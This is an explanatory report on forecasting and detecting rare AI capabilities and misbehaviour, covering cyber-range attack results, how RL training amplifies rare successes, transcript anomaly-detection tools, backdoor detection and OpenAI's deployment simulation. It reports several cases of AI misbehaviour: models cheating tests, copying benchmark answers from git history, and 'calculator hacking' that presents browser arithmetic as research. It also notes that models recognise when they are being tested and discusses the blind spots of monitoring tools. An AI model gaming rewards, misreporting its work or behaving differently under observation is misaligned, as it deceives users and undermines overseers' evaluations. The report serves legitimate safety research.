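A model can solve a problem without using the skill that the problem was meant to test. The new problem that GPT-5.4 Pro solved seems to have become easier because the model found a 2011 paper that the problem's author didn't know about. Two other problems were solved with numerical shortcuts. A shortcut that works on a dangerous task is still a threat, but it may not work on similar tasks.

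### Complete attacks in simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated company networks in which a model tries to carry out an attack from beginning to end. The networks have no active defenders, and the model starts with access to them. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step range, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

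With so few attempts, these rates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 7% to 65% for three successes in ten attempts, and 26% to 88% for six in ten. The difference between the two models on The Last Ones could easily be chance. The earlier lack of success on Cooling Tower is also weak evidence of inability, because a model that could complete it 5% of the time would fail all ten attempts 60% of the time.

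AISI records how many steps each run finishes and plots the average alongside the worst and best runs, so it can see progress before a model completes a range. To see why the best run is useful, suppose that each of 32 steps succeeds with the same probability and a run ends at the first failure.

| Success rate per step | Average steps completed | Typical best of ten runs | Runs that complete all 32 steps |
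|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 7 | 0.001% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 12 | 0.08% |
| 0.9 | 8.7 | 25 | 3.4% |
| 0.96 | 17.5 | 32 | 27% |
| 0.98 | 23.3 | 32 | 52% |

When the average run finishes fewer than nine steps, the best of ten typically gets to step 25. A tester could learn from this that the later steps are within the model's ability, even if none of the ten runs finishes the task. The best result tends to improve with more runs, so comparing one model's best of ten with another's best of 100 would be misleading. Real steps also vary in difficulty, and a model may get stuck at one it can't do.

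The amount of computing allowed per attempt can matter as much as the number of attempts. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its cyber ranges, and found that performance would probably keep improving beyond that. On a separate set of narrower cyber tasks, it limits models to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare them over time. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time under this limit, and also solved the sixth every time when the limit was removed. An occasional success under a tight limit may therefore indicate what the same model can do reliably with more computing.

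AISI uses the narrower tasks to estimate the length of task that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. Their success rates on the longest tasks were so close to 100% that the test could no longer measure their limits well.

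Human forecasters had also expected slower progress in hacking. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 percentage points too low. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a maths benchmark, was much closer, at 40% for the end of 2025 compared with an actual score of 40.7%. Accurate forecasts in one field therefore give little reason to trust forecasts in another.

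The range results show that new models can complete attacks that their predecessors did not, but not how often the predecessors would have succeeded in 1,000 attempts. AISI would need to run the older models many more times to find out whether they could already complete these attacks on rare occasions.

### How much warning a rare success gives

If a model's odds of success double at regular intervals, the warning time follows from its current success rate. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a rate of 1 in 1,000 means odds of 1 to 999. With a current rate p and a doubling time D, the time until the model succeeds half the time is:

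lead time = D × log₂((1 − p)/p)

If a model succeeds in 1 of 1,000 attempts, the odds of success must double 9.96 times to reach a 50% success rate. If the odds double monthly, that takes about ten months, and reaching 90% takes just over three months more.

If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, a test of 100 attempts has about a 10% chance of producing a success, while a test of 1,000 has about a 63% chance. Testing ten times as many samples lets a developer detect a success rate ten times lower, so the warning comes about 3.3 doublings of the success rate earlier.

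Whether the odds double at a steady pace matters a great deal. Under PassUntil's law, growth slows as success becomes more common. The last two columns both assume that the success rate initially doubles in a month. One then assumes that the odds keep doubling every month, and the other that models grow in size by a constant factor each month and follow PassUntil's law.

| Success rate now | Attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success | Months to a 50% success rate if odds keep doubling | Months to a 50% success rate under PassUntil's law |
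|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 6.6 | 12 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10 | 22 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 13 | 33 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 17 | 45 |

Fitted to the same first month of data, the two curves give warning times that differ by a factor of about two or more. The tasks on which Hu and colleagues saw acceleration would become reliable sooner than their law predicts, and a developer can't tell from the first few successes whether a task is one of these.

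The doubling time is also unknown at first. Suppose a team makes 3,000 attempts a month, and the success rate starts at 1 in 1,000 and doubles monthly. The team should see about three successes in the first month and 12 two months later. With numbers this small, the team could easily estimate a doubling time anywhere from three to eight weeks. About eight doublings would remain before the model succeeds half the time, so the forecast for reaching that point would range from five and a half to 15 months ahead.

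Regular testing can partly make up for the low chance of seeing a success in any one small test. If the team made only 100 attempts a month under the same conditions, it would have an even chance of seeing its first success by the third monthly test. With ten attempts a month, it would take about six tests to reach an even chance, leaving roughly five months of warning.

Todd's figures provide a rough check on the assumed pace. He writes that he had underestimated progress partly because he hadn't appreciated that, on a logarithmic curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%. On the revised FrontierMath, the best score on the lower tiers rose from 87% in June 2026 to 94% by September, so the odds of success rose from 6.7 to 15.7, which is a doubling every two to three months. At this pace, a success rate of 1 in 1,000 would take 20 to 30 months to reach 50%. This calculation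 is only suggestive, because the score averages many problems, and the odds on one problem can rise much faster than the average.

Misuse of a skill may take longer to become widespread than the skill takes to become reliable in one model. AISI found that the best open-weight model it tested, which anyone can download and run, was 4 to 7 months behind the leading models on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. Defenders therefore have some extra time before a skill is available outside the leading companies' controls, but less than they used to.

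### Faster progress and sudden jumps

If progress speeds up, the warning shortens in proportion. In November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss is a model's average error in predicting text before any later training. For METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to these figures, with a break in February 2026 (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). Before the break, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Afterwards it fell by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

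In PassUntil's formula, success depends on predicting every token of an answer, which is a reason to expect success rates to rise sooner when loss falls faster. If the odds of success accelerated by the same factor of 7.1, the ten months of warning would shrink to about six weeks. A developer that tested every three months could find a success rate of 1 in 100,000 in one test and 96% in the next. The tests would have given almost no usable warning, even though the skill grew smoothly between them.

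The sevenfold figure is probably too extreme for this purpose. Loss measures only the first stage of training, and Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although later training made the newer model far more capable. Capabilities can therefore improve quickly while loss stays flat, and a sharp fall in loss need not speed up their improvement by the same factor. Mowshowitz also reports a concern that the sudden change is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, though he doubts this.

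The fall in loss may also be a single burst of delayed progress. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research to its new models at about the same time. If so, the pace might slow again, but early warning would still be harder, because a company that combines two years of improvements in one model leaves no intermediate models in which testers could have watched a skill go from rare to common.

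Jumps can also happen between versions of one model. The Mythos Preview checkpoint that first completed Cooling Tower was a later version of a model AISI had already tested. A developer that measures success rates only at each major release can miss both the rare successes and when they stop being rare. More frequent tests would help if the skill grew gradually between checkpoints, but perhaps not if its mechanism formed all at once.

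## Does further training turn rare successes into reliable ones?

A developer can make a rare success more common by training the same model further on similar tasks, without building a stronger one. For mathematics and programming, the standard method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program checks the model's answers, and training makes whatever led to the correct ones more likely. This training often starts from a base model, which has learned to predict text and little else.

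Researchers disagree about whether further training only makes existing successes more frequent or also creates new skills. In the first case, a base model's rare successes are close to a full list of what the trained model could do reliably.

### Why a very rare success usually goes unrewarded

For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, often 8 or 16. The program gives each answer a reward r of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. A widely used method called GRPO then calculates an "advantage" for each answer:

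advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In a group of 64 with one correct answer, that answer has an advantage of about 7.9, compared with 1 if half the group were correct. So training reinforces a lone success unusually strongly. But if all 64 answers fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

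The chance that a group contains any success is its pass@k, with k equal to the group size.

| Success rate | Groups of 8 with any success | Groups of 64 with any success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 57% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% | 47% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.08% | 0.6% |

If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a training run that returned to the problem 20 times with 64 answers each time would have only a 12% chance of ever rewarding a success. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives this as the reason standard training struggles to go beyond the base model, since the problems that most require new reasoning produce no reward.

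Training is more likely to amplify a rare success at a skill that many problems need than an equally rare success at a one-off task. A training set of 7,500 problems with eight answers each gives 60,000 attempts per pass, so a success rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce about six successes. If those successful answers share a method, rewarding them could raise the success rate on the whole set.

Even then, the reward doesn't show which part of the answer made it work. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, say it is difficult to assign credit to individual steps because rewards arrive only at the end.

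### Evidence that training amplifies what is already there

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. The pattern held for mathematics, programming and questions about images.

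The table follows one model, Qwen2.5-7B, as it trained on 2,000 competition-style mathematics problems. The researchers held back another 821 problems for testing.

| Training steps | Training problems: success rate per attempt | Training problems: solved within 256 attempts | Test problems: success rate per attempt | Test problems: solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
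| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After training, the model was nearly three times as reliable on the test problems, but the share it could solve at all fell slightly. Many rare successes also stayed unreliable. The base model could solve 69% of the problems within 256 attempts, but a single attempt by the trained model succeeded only 28% of the time.

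Yue and colleagues also list which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, a 30-question competition for American high-school students, a base model solved 23 problems and its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a batch of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and its starting model had solved 19 of those. By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions, raised the share of solved problems at every number of attempts, so a model's own rare successes don't limit what it can learn from a better one.

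*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, September 2026) reached a similar result on easier problems. It found 29 school-level word problems that a small base model got wrong when it always chose its most likely next token, but got right after training. In 64 sampled attempts at each problem, the base model solved all 29 at least once. However, its attempts were right 23.5% of the time on average, so most of these successes were not rare, and the result provides little evidence about abilities that appear once in 10,000 attempts.

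Part of the gain in such experiments comes only from better formatting. Du and colleagues found that a short period of training mostly taught another model to put its answer where the checking program looked for it. The share of answers that were both correct and properly marked rose from 5% to 17.5%, while the share that were correct regardless of format changed much less. After 2,000 more training steps, the share correct regardless of format rose from 30% to 41%, which suggests a modest improvement in reasoning.

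Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured how much of a base model's output has to change to reproduce the gain from further training. Training had raised the model's success rate on 120 AIME problems from 10% to 19.3%. They generated answers with the base model, but substituted the trained model's most likely token wherever it differed from the base model's. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model start with the word "Alright" recovered 35% alone.

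So the base model could already carry out most of each solution, but it seldom made the few choices that led to it. When Zhang and colleagues made the model's likely answers even likelier without any training, its scores on these problems did not consistently improve, so those choices weren't simply the ones it already favoured. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) also supports amplification, concluding that training changes which answers the model gives while its internal representations of arithmetic errors stay much the same.

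Training can also remove a rare success. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that RLVR helps when the model's most common answer is right, but can erase a correct answer that the model rarely gives. If a model answers 12 in 60% of attempts and the correct answer, 15, in 1%, most groups of eight attempts contain no correct answer to reward. Meanwhile, training on other problems makes the model's answers less varied, so 15 may disappear. The evidence comes from one family of models and two mathematics benchmarks.

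### Skills that appeared without an observed success

Mathematics may be a special case because base models have seen so much of it. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on six kinds of task. On AIME, the smaller base model caught up with its trained version at 64 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted. The larger base model did not catch up at any number of attempts tested.

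Training raised the share of Zebra puzzles that models of both sizes solved within many attempts. These puzzles ask the solver to work out from clues who lives in which house. The 7-billion-parameter model, whose training mix included such puzzles, scored 39% on them, while three other models trained from the same base, mainly on mathematics and science, scored 1% or less. Cheng and colleagues suggest that training draws out existing skill in subjects that are common in the base model's data, and is more likely to build new skill in subjects that are rare there.

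They also describe ProRL, in which Liu and colleagues trained a model for much longer than usual. It found solutions that its base model had not found even with extensive sampling, especially on tasks where the base model did badly. This conflicts with the steady narrowing in Yue and colleagues' table, so something besides the number of training steps must matter, probably the variety and difficulty of the tasks.

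In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) give the clearest example of a skill appearing from almost nothing. They invented a programming language for puzzles about sorting robots by their coloured tape, so no model could have seen solutions in its training data. On one family of puzzles, a model with 4 billion parameters never succeeded in 128 attempts.

The model made no progress when the researchers rewarded only fully correct programs. They then gave partial credit for each test a program passed. Partial scores rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with almost no fully correct programs. When the researchers switched back to the all-or-nothing reward, the model's success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps and then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

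A success rate below 1% can still include some successes, however. Each training step used 48 problems with 16 answers each, or 768 attempts. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the model would succeed about once every 13 steps, and at 1 in 200, about four times per step. A developer who counted successes in the training log might therefore have seen a sign of the skill before the average score moved.

There are two reasons to be careful with such counts. First, on a harder family of puzzles, partial scores also rose and levelled off, but the model never produced a fully correct program, so partial progress didn't show which skill the model would learn. Second, early successes can be accidental. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026), a theoretical analysis of long tasks, attributes most rewards during such a plateau to lucky answers that contain mistakes. Meanwhile,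 practice on shorter tasks improves the steps that the long task needs, and the model then succeeds within a few rounds of training.

If that is right, growing reliability on slightly easier tasks could be a better warning than an occasional success on the hard task. The choice of easier tasks matters, though. Sun and colleagues tried two sets of practice puzzles of similar difficulty. Practice on puzzles that involved finding patterns, as the target puzzles did, led to near-complete mastery of the target puzzles, while practice on puzzles that treated colours as binary numbers led to little progress.

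In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for new skills in the kind of mathematics experiment that Yue and colleagues had used. They took problems that a base model had failed 256 times and retested them throughout training. Some became solvable early on, but the total number of solvable problems still fell because the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

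Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems where all eight answers in a group had failed. A model trained with GRPO would learn nothing from these, but their method penalised every wrong answer, which left more probability for answers the model had not yet tried. On difficult benchmarks, the model then solved more problems within 256 attempts than the base model did. A fall in the total can therefore hide new abilities. The team tested only models of about 7 billion parameters, and the largest model in any of these comparisons had 32 billion, so it is unclear whether the same balance of gains and losses holds for the leading commercial models.

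### How the choice of test affects the answer

A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts will usually fail all 256 or even 1,024 attempts in tests like these, so some skills that seem new after further training may have started as very rare successes. Both sides in this dispute could be describing amplification that starts from different success rates.

The way researchers draw samples also affects how many rare successes they find. Many of these studies use a setting called top-p, which discards the least likely tokens at each step. At a top-p of 0.95, the model can choose only among the most likely tokens that together make up about 95% of the probability. This can make a rare solution impossible to sample, even though the model assigns it some probability. Cheng and colleagues found that looser settings increased the number of problems solved when the model had many attempts. A tester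 looking for rare successes should avoid discarding unlikely tokens.

With enough attempts, a model can also reach the right answer by luck. Answers to AIME questions are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning behind some of the rarest successes by hand. The base model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 hard school-level problems, and for five of the six AIME problems they could judge. Guessing is also unlikely to explain their programming results.

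*Beyond Pass@k* shows how badly guessing can distort a comparison. On a set of probability questions with only 30 different answers, a starting model "solved" every question within 8,192 attempts. The paper proposes instead counting the problems that a model gets right at least a given share of the time. Across five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training examples, the starting model got 1.1% of problems right at least 80% of the time, compared with 23.3% for the best trained version. For dangerous skills, this rise in reliability matters even if the trained model can do nothing the starting model couldn't.

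A base model may also have seen a benchmark's questions and answers in its training data, a problem called contamination. Its rare success might then be a partly memorised answer, and further training might only improve its recall. Sun and colleagues avoid this problem by using newly invented puzzles, so their result is stronger evidence of a new skill than a gain on a well-known mathematics test would be.

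### Fine-tuning as an alternative to waiting for an outlier

A developer can also look for a future skill by teaching it to a current model. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used this extra training, called fine-tuning, to make the forecasts described earlier. When they trained on more examples, abilities appeared in weaker models.

They related a model's score on a task to its pretraining loss L:

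score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

The score stays at a floor B until the loss falls below a threshold E, and then rises in a straight line. The threshold depends on the number of training examples D:

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

The researchers fine-tuned a weak model on different amounts of data, fitted this curve, and extended it back to the few examples in an ordinary prompt. The extended curve gave the loss at which a model would show the ability without fine-tuning.

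Researchers used models with 3 billion parameters to correctly predict when the ability would appear in larger ones on four standard tests. Depending on the test, they could predict this about two to four times the training compute in advance. They also tried a difficult programming benchmark, on which Meta's largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of the problems. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion), but the series had no larger model to check this on.

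Unlike waiting for a rare success, fine-tuning can give a signal while the success rate is still too low to measure, and it gives a forecast with a range. It also directly tests what someone could do by training the model further. But it requires access to the model's parameters, a known task and often several hundred examples, which would themselves be dangerous if the skill is dangerous. Outliers sometimes reveal a skill that nobody thought to test, which fine-tuning can't do. Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up the development of an ability or uncovers one that is already there, and they warn that it may work less well for agents that have to combine many skills.

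### From mathematics to dangerous skills

A rare success in a base model is good evidence that training could make the skill reliable if a program can recognise success and the training includes enough similar tasks for the model to succeed at some. It doesn't show that training will do so. None of these studies measured a success rate near 1 in 10,000 on a particular task and then followed that task through training. Finding no successes is even weaker evidence that training won't produce the skill, because partial credit, easier practice tasks or a stronger model's solutions can teach a skill that the base model never showed.

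Hacking resembles the mathematics and programming in these experiments. A program can check whether an attack worked and give partial credit for each step, and training on ordinary programming may help even if it includes no attacks. A rare success at hacking is therefore a fairly serious sign. Training a model this way to make a biological weapon is much harder, because no program can easily check whether a recipe works. A rare correct recipe would be less likely to become common through such training, although a model could still learn the skill from written examples.

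Rare misbehaviour can spread through the same process without anyone intending to teach it. If a model can't solve a programming problem honestly but finds a way to fool the tests in one of 64 attempts, GRPO gives the cheat an advantage of 7.9, the same as it would give a lone honest solution. Training at OpenAI has reinforced misbehaviour in this way. A cheat that always fools the checker can also spread faster than a difficult skill, because it may work on many different problems.

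## How can unusual behaviour be found when nobody knows what to look for?

Searching for behaviours that nobody has named is a form of anomaly detection, which means finding items that don't fit the pattern of the rest. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes two approaches for AI agents. One checks signals extracted from the record of an agent's actions. The other uses a language model to judge the actions in context. Context matters because deleting a file may be normal in one task and alarming in another.

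*TraceAegis* (2025) describes a method that learns which sequences of steps an agent takes in normal work, and under what conditions. It then flags any sequence that is new or breaks those conditions. If a customer-service agent always looks up an order before refunding it, a refund without a lookup would trigger an alarm. The method would miss misbehaviour already in the records it learned from, and a new model that behaves differently but harmlessly could trigger many alarms.

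### Conversations as points on a map

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Embedding each conversation makes it a point in a space. A strange conversation might lie far from the others, and conversations that show a new habit might form a small cluster.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of the same name that Anthropic built on this idea. Claude summarises each conversation, and the system embeds the summaries and groups them by k-means, which places a set number of centres and assigns each summary to the nearest one. Claude then names the clusters. On 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

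Clio was good at finding misuse that no single conversation would reveal. For example, it found a large cluster of requests for search-engine keywords on the same topic, sent from many accounts. Each request looked harmless, but the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them.

Clio is much less suited to finding rare events. It groups conversations using k-means, which assigns every conversation to the nearest cluster, so an isolated one may be hidden under a label that doesn't describe it. To protect privacy, Clio also discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts, except in safety investigations by authorised staff. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding, for example, a single case of extreme misuse.

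Anthropic (2026) has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let three outside research groups use it, each on about 250,000 conversations. A behaviour that occurs in 1 of 100,000 conversations would appear two or three times in such a sample, probably too few to form its own cluster.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), which gives guidance for those groups, lists other weaknesses. If a researcher asks what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find a problem in every one, however small. Cluster names also tend to overstate harm. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so a small new cluster may be an accident of the grouping. Anthropic measured the tool's accuracy only for conversation topics, and says nobody should cite those figures for judgements about how a model behaved.

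### Models that read transcripts

A language model can also read complete transcripts and report what it finds. Transluce, a research organisation, built a tool called Docent for this. In Transluce's example, a model checks each transcript separately for some behaviour, such as trying to open files that don't exist, and a second step groups the results by cause.

Docent has found unexpected behaviour. In one case, GPT-4o began writing nonsense about "chestnut facts" after repeatedly failing a task. Docent also found that some of GPT-4o's failures on InterCode, a benchmark relevant to hacking, came from missing software packages. Installing them raised the model's success rate from 68.6% to 78%, which shows that a faulty test environment can make a skill look rarer than it is.

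Transluce now offers an agent that takes open-ended requests, such as finding the main reasons a model fails. However, Transluce's sample instructions specify "prevalent" failures, so the agent would pass over anything that happened only once. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a related AISI tool, Inspect Scout, as scanning transcripts for predefined issues, such as a badly configured environment or signs that a model knows it is being tested. The examples from Docent show that automated readers can find unexpected behaviour, but not how much of it they miss.

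A reader can also see misbehaviour without recognising it. On one coding benchmark, some agents used the git log command to search a project's history for the official solution. Zhong and colleagues showed one of these searches to Claude Opus 4.6, which called it "a routine investigation step". The model recognised the problem only after they gave it a report describing the exploit.

### Comparing a model with other models

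Zhong and colleagues built Hodoscope to help people find such behaviour without describing it first. It splits transcripts into individual actions, has a model summarise each one without project-specific details, and places the summaries on a two-dimensional map. It then compares how densely different groups of actions, such as those of different models, fill each part of the map:

difference = density of this group − average density of the other groups

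People start their review where the difference is largest. On Commit0, a benchmark that asks agents to rewrite deleted code, starting there led the researchers to a cluster of actions in which the model MiniMax-M2.5 copied the deleted code from the project's history. After the benchmark's maintainers removed that history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

The table gives the average position of the first confirmed case of misbehaviour when a person reads one group's actions in different orders.

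| Reading order | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Actions that fit the other groups' clusters least | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Actions spread as widely as possible across the map | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Picking widely scattered points was worse on average than reading at random, probably because most odd actions are harmless. A model's habitual misbehaviour forms a dense cluster that other models lack. These tests were fairly easy in one respect, because the misbehaviour made up about 1% or more of the group's actions. Zhong and colleagues warn that behaviour that appears in only one run may not form a visible cluster, and that comparing groups helps less when they all misbehave equally often.

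Naming specific behaviours to look for doesn't always improve automated monitoring. Researchers added six examples of cheating to the instructions of four models that were looking for it. Two weaker models improved, but GPT-5.4-mini, the best of the four, got worse. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the share of cheating it caught fell from 86% to 58%.

Model diffing compares two models more directly. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) evaluates a version in which researchers collect both models' answers to the same prompts and use software to propose how the models differ. A language model proposed differences about as well overall as a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into recognisable features.

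*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares the internal features of models with different designs. It found features linked to censoring topics sensitive in China, claiming American superiority and reproducing copyrighted text. Strengthening or weakening these features changed the models' answers accordingly.

These are broad tendencies that many prompts can reveal. A difference that appears on one prompt in a million usually stays hidden. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also notes that researchers who compare a model before and after fine-tuning find it hard to tell which features came from the fine-tuning.

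### Unusual activity inside the network

A prompt can cause unusual activity inside a model even if the output looks normal. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, used this to look for behaviours that only a narrow kind of prompt triggers. They took a second model that they assumed to be clean and trained it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. This teaches it the suspect's normal processing but not the hidden behaviour, so the two models should differ most on prompts close to the trigger. One of their scores adds up the mismatch over all the layers:

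score = Σ (1 − cosine similarity of the two models' activations)

In one test, the suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user was enthusiastic about Harry Potter. The researchers ranked 518 groups of ten prompts by the mismatch and measured how well the top ten groups matched the ones most relevant to the trigger. On a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1, the method scored 0.74 and random ordering averaged 0.01. For seven other backdoors (behaviours deliberately trained into a model), it scored between 0.30 and 0.68. Training a model to evade the method didn't suppress the signal unless it also weakened the behaviour.

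The method depends on some prompts being near the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues added a few groups of such prompts by hand, arguing that any large collection would contain them. The method also requires access to the suspect model's internals and a comparison model that doesn't share the hidden behaviour. Because the score depends only on the prompt, the method suits behaviours that rare prompts trigger reliably. If a model misbehaves at random in 1 of 10,000 answers to an ordinary prompt, that prompt's score may not be unusual.

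### Replaying real conversations with an unreleased model

All of these searches work better on material that resembles real use. OpenAI's deployment simulation produces such material before a model's release. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. They pick random user messages from recent conversations with an older model, keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
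2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the team's list.
4. Another model, following written instructions, counts each kind of misbehaviour on the list. The rates are the forecast for the new model.
5. After release, the team repeats the same measurements on real conversations and checks the forecast.

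The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven covered harmful content, such as hate or encouraging delusions, and most of the other nine were about deception, such as making up a tool's results.

OpenAI's older tests reuse prompts that previously made a model misbehave. They cover only nine of the categories, which gives 27 comparisons across three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of the 13, while the older tests did so in seven. Three of the older tests' six misses were for extremism, where no model had failed them, so they could not predict a direction. The gap was smaller over all 27 comparisons, with 20 correct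 predictions from the simulation and 16 from the older tests.

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), predicted and observed rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 20 categories for each of three releases. The median error was a factor of 1.5. The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 using the simulation's predictions and about 0.87 using the assumption that every rate stayed the same as for GPT-5.2.

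Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat this simple assumption, but the results did not support it. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, although a developer can't know in advance which those will be. The team revised the forecasts after GPT-5.4's release to make the simulation more realistic, but nobody on the team had looked at the real outcomes by then.

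GPT-5.4's rate of misbehaviour was within a factor of six of GPT-5.2's in every category, and within a factor of 1.5 in nine of them. An older model's rate can therefore be a useful forecast of a close successor's, at least for kinds of misbehaviour that the older model already shows.

### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 misbehaved in a new way that nobody had been tracking. It used its web-browsing tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had done a search. If asked for 17% of 2,340, for example, it might enter the calculation into the browser and present this as research. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and classes it as reward hacking, in which a model exploits the way training scores it.

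When Williams and colleagues later simulated GPT-5.1's release with conversations from GPT-5, their automated audit found calculator hacking. The original conversations didn't need to contain this behaviour, because GPT-5.1 wrote new replies and behaved the same way in them as it later did with real users. Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 also had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study, so a random sample would include many cases. The audit would therefore have detected it before release, but this is a single success with a fairly frequent behaviour that the researchers already knew about.

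The forecast for GPT-5.4 was much less accurate. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a better forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real service, including how tools work. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the service, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

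An error like this could also hide a new behaviour completely. At the real rate, calculator hacking would appear about 70 times in 200,000 replies, but at the simulated rate it would appear only three or four times. The team assumes its audit will notice any new kind of misbehaviour that appears at least ten times. The team also bases the study's detection limit of about 30 cases per million on this assumption. At that rate, a behaviour would occur about 20 times in the 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, with at most a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times.

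The simulation cannot find much rarer failures, such as those that occur once in ten million conversations. It also produces only one reply per conversation, so it may miss behaviour that develops over several turns.

Simulation has an advantage over ordinary tests, which models often recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it identified at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. A model that behaves well only when it classifies a conversation as a test is therefore more likely to misbehave in a simulation than in a traditional test.

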